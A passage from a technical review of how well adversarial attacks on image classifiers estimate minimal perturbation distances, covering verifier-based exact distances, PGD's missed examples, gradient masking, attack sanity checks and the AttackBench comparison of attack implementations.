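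To estimate the exact distance for individual images, Marro and Lombardi tried quantile regression, which fits a line that a chosen share of the exact distances should fall below. With the share set at 1%, the line gives a cautious estimate from the attack distance, one that should be too high for only one image in a hundred. They fitted the line on four-fifths of the images and checked it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been checked. In 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the exact distances fell below the line. In the other combination, the share averaged 4.1% and varied a lot between fifths.

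This is a strong result, and using the line takes little compute once it has been fitted. It is still not a certificate, because it allows an expected one image in a hundred to break the bound, and an adversary could look for those images. Fitting the line also requires exact distances for the same network, which are available only where one could run the verifier anyway. The experiment doesn't show that a line fitted on one network would work on another, and the range of overestimates, from 0.3% to 8.8%, suggests caution in trying.

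The same method was less accurate in the opposite direction. A line meant to lie above 99% of the exact distances lay above only about 90% of them on the adversarially trained MNIST A network. This is probably because attacks often find the exact minimum or come very close to it. Many points therefore lie almost on the line where the attack distance equals the exact distance, and a slight shift in the fitted line moves it past many of them.

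### PGD against exact accuracy

Tjeng and colleagues compared the adversarial error (100% minus robust accuracy) found by PGD with the exact value at fixed ℓ∞ budgets. The exact value is known for five MNIST networks because the verifier determined, for every test image, whether an attack within the budget could succeed. Four of these are convolutional networks that share the 4,804-ReLU architecture and were trained to minimise a provable bound on the damage an attack could do at the budget listed. The fifth is a fully connected network trained adversarially.

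| Network | Budget | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

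The last column is calculated from the three before it. The network misclassifies 26.13% of the images with no attack, and an attack with a budget of 0.4 can raise that by at most 22.85 percentage points. PGD raised it by 13.09 points and missed the other 9.76, which is 43% of the correctly classified images that it could have fooled. Measured with PGD, the network's robust accuracy was 60.8%, while the true value was 51.0%.

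PGD also missed adversarial examples on the CIFAR-10 networks, where the exact error is known only as a range because the verifier could not settle a few images. At 2/255, PGD found an error of 48.23%, and the exact value is between 49.84% and 50.20%. At 8/255, PGD found 76.52%, and the exact value is between 77.29% and 77.60%. These gaps look small partly because the networks misclassified 39% and 73% of the images without an attack. At 2/255, PGD missed at least 15% of the images that the network classified correctly but an attack could change to an error.

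### Why small distance errors can become large accuracy errors

An attack that overestimates the exact distance by a few percent can still misstate accuracy by ten points. A minimum-norm attack wrongly counts an input as robust at budget ε only when the exact distance is at most ε and the attack distance is above it. If the attack overshoots by a fraction r on every input, this happens for inputs with exact distances between ε/(1 + r) and ε. With r = 5% and ε = 0.4, this range is about 0.381 to 0.4. The error in accuracy is the share of all inputs in this range, which can be zero or very large.

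Models A and B from the ten-input example show both cases. Suppose an attack overshoots by 5% on every input. At a budget of 0.6, A's true accuracy is 50%, but its two inputs at distance 0.6 now appear to be at 0.63, so its measured accuracy is 70%. B has no inputs between 0.4 and 0.9, so its measured accuracy is the correct 50%. A therefore appears to lead by 20 points when the models are actually tied, even though the attack has the same 5% error on both.

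Overestimating the distances has a limited effect on measured accuracy when the distances are spread smoothly. If they follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, as on the MNIST network mentioned above, a 4% overestimate raises measured accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, and a 13% overestimate raises it by up to 10. The error is largest at budgets near the median distance. If the distances cluster more tightly, the same overestimates raise measured accuracy more.

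Training a network for a particular budget can leave many images with exact distances just below that budget, where training almost succeeded. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by exact distance and computed PGD's success rate in each group. PGD rarely failed when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. They warn that someone could therefore make a network appear robust when it is not, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget.

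Crowding near the budget probably doesn't fully explain PGD's misses on the 0.4 network. For a 4% overestimate to account for them, 43% of the vulnerable images would need exact distances between 0.385 and 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues also found that, at the same exact distance, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets, even when the distance was well below either budget. So the networks themselves seem harder to attack. A fixed-budget attack gives no distance for the inputs it misses, so its failures can't be converted into an overestimate of the distance.

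PGD in this analysis also had only one random starting point, so a stronger attack could do better than 39.22% on that network. The number of steps can matter as much as the number of starts. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They measured 7.11% robust accuracy after five steps and less than 0.1% after 100. In the first analysis, more starts and steps would probably have brought PGD closer to 48.98%, though how close is unclear.

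### Missing inputs

Marro and Lombardi's averages leave out the cases that MIPVerify could not solve exactly, even with up to two hours for each of the main runs. These were about 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, but 44% on the CIFAR-10 B network with standard training.

Attacks may do worse on the missing images. In the ℓ∞ runs of Carlini and colleagues on the ordinary network, Reluplex mostly failed to finish on images where the attack distance was long. A long attack distance can mean that the input is robust or that the attack missed a closer adversarial example, and nobody can tell which without the verifier.

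Excluding hard images doesn't appear to be the main reason the average overestimates are low. The three CIFAR-10 C networks offer a partial check, because MIPVerify solved every image on them and so none were excluded for difficulty. The pool's overestimates on these networks were 2.1%, 3.1% and 2.4%, close to the CIFAR-10 average of 2.21%. Among the other networks, those with a larger share of unsolved images don't tend to have smaller overestimates. The largest overestimate, 8.8%, comes from a network with 97% of its images solved.

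If the pool overshot by 20% on every unsolved image, and those images' distances were otherwise typical, the average overshoot would rise from 4.1% to 6.0% on MNIST and from 2.2% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10. The averages would still be small, but the tail would change much more, since the pool's distance would be 20% too high for about one image in eight on MNIST and one in six on CIFAR-10. Future studies could narrow this uncertainty by reporting the solver's best lower bound for each unsolved image, which limits how far the attack can have overshot.

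### Unusual networks

The choice of networks is a more serious limitation than the missing images. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. They therefore chose the networks partly for being easy to verify, and attacks may also come closer to the exact distance on such networks. Five of the six architectures have a single layer of ReLUs and the sixth has two, so the experiments give almost no evidence about how the overestimate changes with depth.

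Adversarial training in this study used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on MNIST, a sixth of the usual 0.3, and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The MNIST results of Tjeng and colleagues suggest that PGD misses more adversarial examples as the training budget grows. Attacks may therefore overestimate distances by more than the 2023 averages suggest on the most robust networks, where evaluators most need reliable distances.

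The CIFAR-10 networks trained for stable ReLUs were also inaccurate, classifying only 32% to 37% of the test images correctly. Marro and Lombardi measure the distance to any change in the predicted class, so probably about two-thirds of the measurements on those networks start from an image that is already misclassified. These measurements are a fair test of whether an attack can find the nearest boundary, but they are less informative about correctly classified images, which are the ones that matter in a robustness evaluation and may lie at different distances from the boundary.

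Marro and Lombardi tuned the attacks' strong settings by hand for about three months. They tuned on the first 250 test images of each dataset and left those images out of the results, so the settings could not be fitted to the measured images. They could still have been fitted to the networks, however. The same seven attacks will probably do worse on a new model with default settings, and the Brendel–Bethge attack shows that the difference can be large.

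The evidence on larger networks is indirect. Croce and Hein write that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the minimal distance. On large networks, an overestimate is detected only when another attack finds a closer adversarial example, so errors shared by all attacks go undetected. These shared errors can be measured only on small networks, where the exact distance is known, and the strong pool's error there is 2% to 4%.

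### Reusing the exact distances

Exact distances take a lot of computation, but they can be reused. Marro and Lombardi released theirs as a dataset called UG100, together with the networks, the code and the adversarial examples that each attack found. Without running a verifier, the developer of a new attack can test it on the same images and networks and measure how much it overestimates the exact distances. Researchers can also use the dataset to look for features that distinguish the images on which attacks do badly.

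Like the study it comes from, UG100 covers only ℓ∞ and uses small, mostly shallow networks. A high score would show that an attack finds the nearest boundary when the network has few linear pieces. A low score would be more informative, because there is little reason to expect an attack that badly overestimates the minimal distance on these networks to be accurate on harder ones.

The same comparison can help interpret verification results that stop short of an exact distance, as many of those from Bosman and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. If a well-tuned pool of attacks overshot by only a few percent on these networks too, the robustness curve drawn from attacks would be the better estimate. Where the attack distance and the largest proven budget are far apart, the true distance would then be much closer to the attack distance. The results from small networks make this plausible for standard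 training, but the missed examples at a budget of 0.4 are a reason not to assume it for networks trained to be robust.

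## Why do attacks miss the nearest adversarial example?

Following the gradient can lead an attack away from the nearest error, as the one-input network from the discussion of exact distances shows. Its score is 1.0 at x = 0, and it makes an error once the score falls to 0, which happens at 2.0 on the right and at −1.2 on the left. At x = 0 the score falls by 0.5 for each unit moved right and rises when x moves left. An attack that follows the gradient therefore goes right and stops at 2.0, which overestimates the true distance of 1.2 by 67%. To reach the nearer error, it would first have to cross a peak at x = −0.2, where the score is 1.1. The score falls again beyond the peak, so an attack that starts anywhere left of −0.2 finds the error at −1.2.

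The error at 2.0 is a local minimum of the distance. All the errors close to it are farther from x = 0, so no small move improves on it, even though a nearer error exists elsewhere. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a search ends at that solution. Here the basin of the nearest error is everything left of −0.2, and the original input lies outside it.

A fixed-budget attack can get stuck in the same way. With a budget of 1.5, a search from x = 0 moves right until it reaches the limit, where the score is still 0.25. It finds no error, although every point between −1.5 and −1.2 is misclassified. A random start between −1.5 and 1.5 lands in the left basin 43% of the time, so ten independent starts would all miss that basin only about 0.3% of the time.

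### Evidence from exact solutions

In their 2017 Reluplex study, Carlini and colleagues knew the exact solutions, so they could see where the Carlini–Wagner attack went wrong. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most target classes, then settled in a worse local minimum. When they moved the starting point a small step from the original image towards the exact solution, gradient descent converged to that solution, but random steps did not help much.

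The better basin therefore began close to the original image, but only in certain directions. Random steps probably failed because the images have so many pixels. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√784, or 0.036, along any particular direction, and is as likely to move backwards as forwards. An attacker who doesn't already know the exact solution has no easy way to choose the helpful step.

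The attack's misses also clustered by image. This is probably because attacks on different target classes all begin by lowering the score of the same correct class, so a misleading slope near the image affects most of them. If so, trying nine targets is less likely to find the nearest adversarial example than making nine independent attempts.

Basins also explain the earlier finding that PGD failed more often on images whose exact distance was close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that PGD succeeds exactly when it starts in the basin of some adversarial example, so with one random start, its chance of success is the share of the allowed region that these basins cover. Tjeng and colleagues expected this share to shrink as the exact distance approached the budget, because fewer of the allowed perturbations would be adversarial.

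Their success rates come from one run per image, averaged over each range of distances, so they can't show whether PGD has a moderate chance on every image or almost none on some. How much restarts can help depends on which is true. Ten starts all miss about once in 1,000 attempts if the basins cover half the allowed region, but 90% of the time if they cover 1%. In the second case, a 95% chance of success takes about 300 starts.

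PGD doesn't consistently miss more often on networks with more ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a convolutional MNIST architecture with ten times as many ReLUs as the 4,804-ReLU one. At a budget of 0.3, PGD missed about 34% of the vulnerable images on the larger network and 21% on the smaller, but at 0.1 it missed 7% on the larger and 11% on the smaller.

### Gradient masking

In the examples so far, the gradient is correct but leads to the wrong place. Gradient masking is a property of a model whose gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist. As Carlini and colleagues stress in their 2019 guide to evaluation, masking can make an attack fail without reducing the set of adversarial perturbations. Attack distances then rise while the minimal distances stay the same. (Masking can also distort the CLEVER score, which relies on sampled gradients.)

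Saturation is the easiest form to demonstrate. If we treat the one-input network's score as the correct class's lead over a single wrong class, we can multiply both logits by 110 without changing any of the classifier's answers, so the errors remain at −1.2 and 2.0. But many attacks work by increasing the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead. Its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). At x = 0, the scaling raises m from 1 to 110, which shrinks the slope from 0.27 to about 10⁻⁴⁸, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. With a gradient of zero, the attack never leaves x = 0 and finds no adversarial example. Defensive distillation defeated early attacks in much the same way.

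Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, where the output stays constant between two levels and then jumps. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step to compute the network's output but computes the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This works well if the step alters the image only slightly, as JPEG compression usually does.

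Gradients can also be too noisy to follow. A defence may transform each input at random, so the gradient differs between runs, or the loss may change erratically between neighbouring inputs. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the loss over many random draws and follows the gradient of the average.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, measured how much such problems matter. They repeated the original evaluations of seven published defences, most of them already known to have been evaluated wrongly, and then repaired the attacks. They also ran APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack, with two losses. One was cross-entropy. The other, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the correct class's lead by a gap between high-ranking logits, so multiplying all the logits by 110 leaves it unchanged. The table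 gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence:

| Defence | Main problem | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Step without a derivative | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
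| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack detector (Yu and colleagues) | Very small gradients | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, search trapped | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The repaired attacks show that almost none of the reported robustness was real. For k-Winners-Take-All, the repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the input and took more steps. Some runs still had not converged, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

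The two APGD columns show that neither loss is best for every model. DLR broke defensive distillation completely, while cross-entropy failed on 99% of the images. On the attack detector, cross-entropy left 3% accuracy and DLR left 68%. DLR also did worse on deep neural rejection, a defence with an extra class for suspicious inputs. Its scores become almost equal far from the training data, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

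For JPEG compression, the original attack and both APGD runs targeted a copy of the model without the compression. The images they produced often failed to fool the real model. The repaired attack used BPDA on the whole defence.

### Mistakes in the setup

An attack can also fail on a model with good gradients because the person running it chose poor settings. On the one-input network, 100 steps of 0.01 to the right reach only x = 1.0, so the attack finds no error. A single step of 3.0 finds an error, but one that is 1.5 times as far away as the boundary on that side.

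Attacks can miss the nearest adversarial example because they stop after too few steps. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence used 10 steps of PGD and left 48% accuracy, which fell to zero with 100 steps. AutoAttack's default limits can also be too low. Liang and colleagues ran its APGD and FAB attacks past the default number of steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. The defaults usually stopped the search before it found its best result, and the number of steps needed varied from image to image. Later improvements shorten the distance FAB finds, whereas in APGD they raise the loss, which can change robust accuracy only if the attack had not already caused an error.

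**Target class.** The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest, so an attack that targets only that class can miss a closer adversarial example. Targeting every other class in turn avoids this, but takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

Implementation errors can also make an attack miss the nearest adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even when it was not adversarial and an earlier one was. In the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, this mistake discarded a valid adversarial example on 23% of the images. The fix is to record the best point found so far, which for a minimum-norm attack is the closest adversarial point.

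The loss and the algorithm also influence what kind of perturbation an attack finds. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues compared the perturbations that different attacks produced on 500 ImageNet images. They measured how widely each perturbation was spread over the pixels by dividing its ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm. When the attacks used the same norm, cross-entropy and a loss based on the correct class's lead gave different spreads, and a general-purpose optimiser gave more varied perturbations than APGD or FAB. They conclude that a reliable evaluation needs several attacks, since one attack may rarely produce the kind of perturbation that works on a given image. This is plausible, but their fixed-budget comparison used a model without adversarial training so that every attack would succeed. It therefore shows that attacks find different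 perturbations, but not that one attack fails on images where another succeeds.

They also argue that the minimal distance is more reliable than robust accuracy because it doesn't depend on the number of solutions. This is true of the exact distance, but an attack can overestimate that distance, for example by stopping at 2.0 when the minimum is 1.2.

### Attacks that escape these failures

The simplest remedy is to restart the attack from several random offsets. According to Carlini and colleagues, this can shorten the distances an attack finds by up to 10%, and at least ten starting points have worked well. The gap to the exact solution was often 30% or 40% in the 2017 study, so random restarts probably close only part of the worst gaps.

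Carlini and colleagues also recommend targeted attacks, even when any misclassification counts as success. Many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score, while targeted attacks raise the score of a chosen wrong class, so the two can follow different paths from the same starting point. They don't report how much targeted attacks help.

Another approach solves directly for the nearest error within one linear piece of a ReLU network, then moves to a neighbouring piece and solves again. On the one-input network, it would find the error at 2.0 in the first piece and the one at 1.2 in the second, because it doesn't need the score to keep falling between them. A large network has far too many pieces to check every one, so the result is only an upper bound on the minimal distance.

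Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem of masked gradients. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class and moves along the class boundary towards the original image. Carlini and colleagues report that its distances are often comparable to those of the best gradient-based attacks, but that it needs many more queries. Attacks of this kind can need over 100,000 queries per image, and they tend to fail against models that add randomness to their predictions.

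Tuning an existing attack to the model also helps. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made the loss, update rule and step-size schedule of the minimum-norm attack FMN interchangeable, which gave 12 combinations. For each model and combination, they ran 32 trials to find the settings with the smallest median ℓ∞ distance, using a statistical model of the earlier results to guide the later trials. They then ran the best combinations on 1,000 separate images per dataset.

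Compared with default FMN, the top-ranked combination lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points on nine robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and by 1.9 to 2.6 points on three ImageNet models at 4/255. The default settings had therefore made all 12 models look slightly more robust than they were.

The advantage over APGD is less clear, as tuning brought FMN roughly level with it at the usual budget. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they count the best of three tuned combinations for each model. The top-ranked combination alone beat the better of the two APGD versions on four of those models, lost on four and tied on one. It won on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

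The best settings differed between models, so an evaluator can't just copy them from one model to another. DLR was the best loss on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but the plain difference between logits did better on two of the three ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10, five of the 27 leading combinations used the smallest step size the search allowed, so even smaller steps might have improved them. Tuning one combination took about four and a half minutes on a single graphics processor, and tuning all 12 took just under an hour.

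### Sanity checks

Several inexpensive checks can expose a weak attack. Most come from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, and Pintor and colleagues turned some of the others into automatic tests:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | The attack doesn't reach 100% success |
| Double the number of steps | The attack finds more errors or shorter distances |
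| Look at the last 10 steps | The best loss still improved by 1% or more of its total range |
| Compute the gradient at a few inputs | It is zero, or the program returns an error |
| Sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | The loss changes by 10% or more on average |
| Compare with a single-step attack | The single step does better |
| Compare with a gradient-free attack, image by image | It succeeds where the gradient-based attack fails |
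| Try many random perturbations | They find errors that the attack missed |
| Fix the random choices of a randomised defence | The attack still fails |

The first check raises the budget in the large-budget test described earlier until every image has an adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues applied it to six defences, most of them from RobustBench, running APGD with both losses on ten images per defence. APGD failed on all ten images for one defence and on two to five images for each of the others. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The test proves that APGD missed adversarial examples, but these may lie well beyond 8/255, so it doesn't show how much a better attack would lower robust accuracy at that budget. Ten images are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

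Comparing gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free attack is the most direct test for gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks have more information, so they should rarely do worse on any image. RobustBench flags an entry as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues object that gradient-free attacks need a lot of computation and may also fail to find the errors, in which case no flag appears. Random perturbations are an even weaker test because they may cause errors only at several times the minimal distance, as they did on Marro and Lombardi's small networks.

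Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack has found the minimum. On the one-input network, an attack from x = 0 with a sensible step size has a clear gradient and a smooth loss, converges, always succeeds when the perturbation size is unlimited, and gains nothing from more steps, yet the distance it finds is 67% larger than the minimum. Random sampling would reveal the problem here, because a fifth of the points between −2 and 2 are errors to the left of 0, but it would rarely do so on images with hundreds of pixels. Liang and colleagues propose an optimiser that tests whether it has reached a point where small moves bring no improvement. The error at 2.0 would also pass that test, because it is a local minimum.

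## How much do minimum-norm attacks disagree?

On networks too large for exact distances, attacks can still be compared with one another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 attack implementations on the same images and models and scored each from 0 to 100% by how near it came to the best distances that any of them found. The scores varied widely, ranging from 4.3% to 98.4% for ℓ2 perturbations on the CIFAR-10 model from Wang and colleagues.

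### Comparing distances on each input

Suppose attack P finds distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on four inputs, and attack Q finds 2, 2, 2 and 3 on the same four. Q has the lower mean (2.25 against 3) and the lower median (2 against 2.5), yet P finds a closer adversarial example for the first input. An evaluator who ran only Q would overestimate that input's robustness, reporting a distance twice the one P found.

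Two attacks can also have the same average but disagree on individual inputs, which only an input-by-input comparison reveals. A third attack that found distances of 1, 2, 3 and 3 would have the same mean as Q, but it would overshoot on the third input, while Q overshoots on the first.

A fair comparison also requires running the attacks on the same models with the same amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that papers proposing new attacks have used different models and different measures, such as the success rate at one perturbation budget or the median distance, so readers can't compare results across papers. AttackBench limits queries because giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't equalize computation. A step often takes one forward and one backward pass, but some attacks also restart or tune their own settings, which multiplies the total.

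### The AttackBench experiments

The benchmark uses nine models. Five classify CIFAR-10 images:

- an undefended network;
- a network trained for certified robustness;
- a network that Stutz and colleagues trained adversarially to withstand kinds of attack not used in training;
- k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with noisy gradients described above;
- the model from Wang and colleagues.

The other four classify ImageNet photographs; one is undefended and three had adversarial training. The attacks ran on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

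The 102 implementations cover 20 attacks and come from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 on CIFAR-10 but only 35 on ImageNet, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They report 815 experiments, but 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 on four ImageNet models make only 650.

Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model counted the forward and backward passes. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned only the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack could make no more progress. The wrapper also saved the closest adversarial example from the run. The benchmark identified each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that results could be matched image by image.

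AttackBench searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded. In ℓ∞, the search began at 1/255. It doubled the budget after each failure or halved it after each success until it had one budget that worked and one that didn't, then narrowed the gap by binary search. The ten attack runs in each search shared the 2,000 queries, which left about 100 steps per run for an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per step.

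### The attack frontier and the AOI

The attack frontier consists of the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each input. For P and Q, these distances are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The frontier's robustness curve is the lowest the pool can produce, and the score compares each attack's curve with it.

Let E be the smallest budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero, which is the largest distance on the frontier. Let A be the area under the attack's curve from 0 to E, and A* the area under the frontier's curve over the same range. The score is

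AOI = (ρ(0) · E − A) ÷ (ρ(0) · E − A*),

where ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. An attack that finds no error within E leaves accuracy at ρ(0) throughout, so its area is ρ(0) · E and it scores 0. An attack whose area equals the frontier's scores 1. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality for a single model and global optimality when averaged over models. Scionis and colleagues renamed it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI) in 2026.

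Because the area up to E is a mean of capped distances, one can also calculate the score input by input. Each correctly classified input earns an attack a credit of E minus the distance found, or nothing if that distance exceeds E. The AOI is the attack's total credit divided by the frontier's. With E = 3, the example works out as follows:

| Input | P | Q | Frontier | Credit for P | Credit for Q | Greatest possible credit |
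|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both attacks score 0.75. On the last input, P found a distance of 6 and Q found 3, but the difference doesn't affect their scores because the area is measured only up to 3. This cutoff is useful because a failed attack, which has no distance, still gets a finite score. But it also gives the most weight to fragile inputs and ignores the most robust one.

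The AOI doesn't measure percentage error in the distance, so an attack that overshoots by 20% on every input still scores about 95% if the frontier's largest distance is five times its mean. Adding one very robust input can raise every score. Suppose both attacks find a distance of 30 on a fifth input. E is now 30, P scores 108/112 (96%), and Q scores 111/112 (99%). P now ranks below Q because P's miss on the fourth input now lies within the measured range.

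### The strongest attacks in each norm

These are the five highest-ranked attacks for each norm and dataset, with their scores averaged over the models, in per cent. Where several libraries gave similar results, the score is from the best one.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2, PGD-ℓ0 66.7, PDPGD 39.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2, PDPGD 53.6, PGD-ℓ0 39.2 |
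| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4, APGDt 85.4, EAD 70.0 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, APGDt 94.8, ALMA 92.5, EAD 90.7 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, APGDt 92.2, PDGD 91.7, FMN 90.8 | DDN 98.6, APGDt 98.1, BIM 97.3, FMN 97.1, APGD 95.9 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6, PGD 93.2, PDPGD 90.8 | APGDt 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2, BIM 98.0, APGD 97.0 |

σ-zero is a gradient-based attack built for ℓ0. PGD-ℓ0 adapts PGD to the same norm, and VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early. EAD extends the Carlini–Wagner attack to ℓ1. DDN adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately. PDPGD, PDGD and ALMA adjust the weight they give to causing an error during the search. APGDt runs APGD towards several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

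The choice of attack matters most in ℓ0, where the first- and fifth-ranked attacks differ by almost 60 points on CIFAR-10. In ℓ2 on the same dataset, the top five are within about two points of each other. The fixed-budget attacks APGD and APGDt do as well as most minimum-norm attacks once AttackBench adds a search over budgets.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same experiments and names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently do best, but this is true only in particular norms. DDN works only in ℓ2 and σ-zero only in ℓ0, while PDPGD leads in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scores 39.3% in ℓ0.

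Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and none of the attacks in first place uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues take these to be features of a strong attack, but their evidence is a pattern among existing attacks. They didn't add or remove the features one at a time.

### The weakest attacks

In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the Brendel–Bethge attack in the Foolbox library had the lowest average, 32%, followed by DeepFool at 46.8%. In ℓ2, BIM in the ART library had the lowest, 22.6%. The single-step fast gradient method scored 28% in ℓ1, 37.9% in ℓ2 and 62.9% in ℓ∞.

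DeepFool's result contrasts with the tests on small networks, where it was the best single attack on CIFAR-10. Its linear approximation probably describes those shallow networks better than the deep ones in AttackBench. So an attack that performs well on small networks, where the exact distances are known, may not perform well on larger ones.

The Brendel–Bethge attack hardly ran in ℓ1 on three of the five CIFAR-10 models, where it averaged less than one backward pass per image. With Foolbox's default settings, it seems rarely to have found the misclassified starting image it needs, so its low score reflects those settings more than the search itself. The published summary gives its ℓ1 score as 38%, but that figure matches its average success rate. Its scores on the five models average about 24%.

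### Equal averages, different failures

An attack's average can hide a complete failure on one model. Here are the ℓ2 scores of four attacks on the five CIFAR-10 models, in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Stutz and colleagues | k-Winners-Take-All | Wang and colleagues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
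| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |

ALMA and FAB have almost the same average, but ALMA is far from the frontier on two models, while FAB is close to it on the model from Stutz and colleagues but useless on k-Winners-Take-All. DDN and APGD tie for first place, although DDN is almost eight points better on the certified model and almost ten points worse on k-Winners-Take-All. ALMA has the best score of any implementation on the model from Wang and colleagues but is not in the top five overall.

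FAB fooled k-Winners-Take-All on 98% of the images, counting those the model already misclassified, but almost always at distances greater than the largest on the frontier. An attack with no limit on the perturbation can therefore succeed on nearly every image and still give useless estimates of the minimal distance.

FAB's rank in ℓ∞ also depends on this one model, k-Winners-Take-All. On the other four, AdvLib's version of FAB averages 97.8%, just below APGDt's 98.3%. FAB scores only 0.6% on k-Winners-Take-All, which lowers its average over all five to 78.3%. That average is therefore a poor reason to reject FAB for testing an ordinary adversarially trained network.

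No attack reached the frontier on every model. On the certified model in ℓ2, the best implementation scored 88.7%, so the frontier there must combine distances from several attacks that succeed on different images.

### One algorithm in several libraries

An attack's name doesn't determine its result, because libraries implement the same algorithm differently. In ℓ2 on the model from Wang and colleagues, the highest and lowest scores for the same attack were:

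| Attack | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 95.3% (Foolbox) | 23.8% (ART) |
| PGD | 94.9% (TorchAttacks) | 29.4% (AdvLib) |
| FMN | 96.4% (original code and AdvLib) | 48.0% (Foolbox) |
| APGD | 96.0% (original code) | 54.3% (ART) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.5% (CleverHans) | 68.8% (ART) |

Cinà and colleagues note that the top-ranked implementations mostly come from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original authors, but the table shows that choosing by source isn't safe. AdvLib has the worst PGD, Foolbox has the worst FMN, and CleverHans, which rarely appears among the leaders, has the best Carlini–Wagner attack. An advantage in one norm also doesn't carry over to another. In ℓ∞ on the same model, all three versions of FMN score 98.7%.

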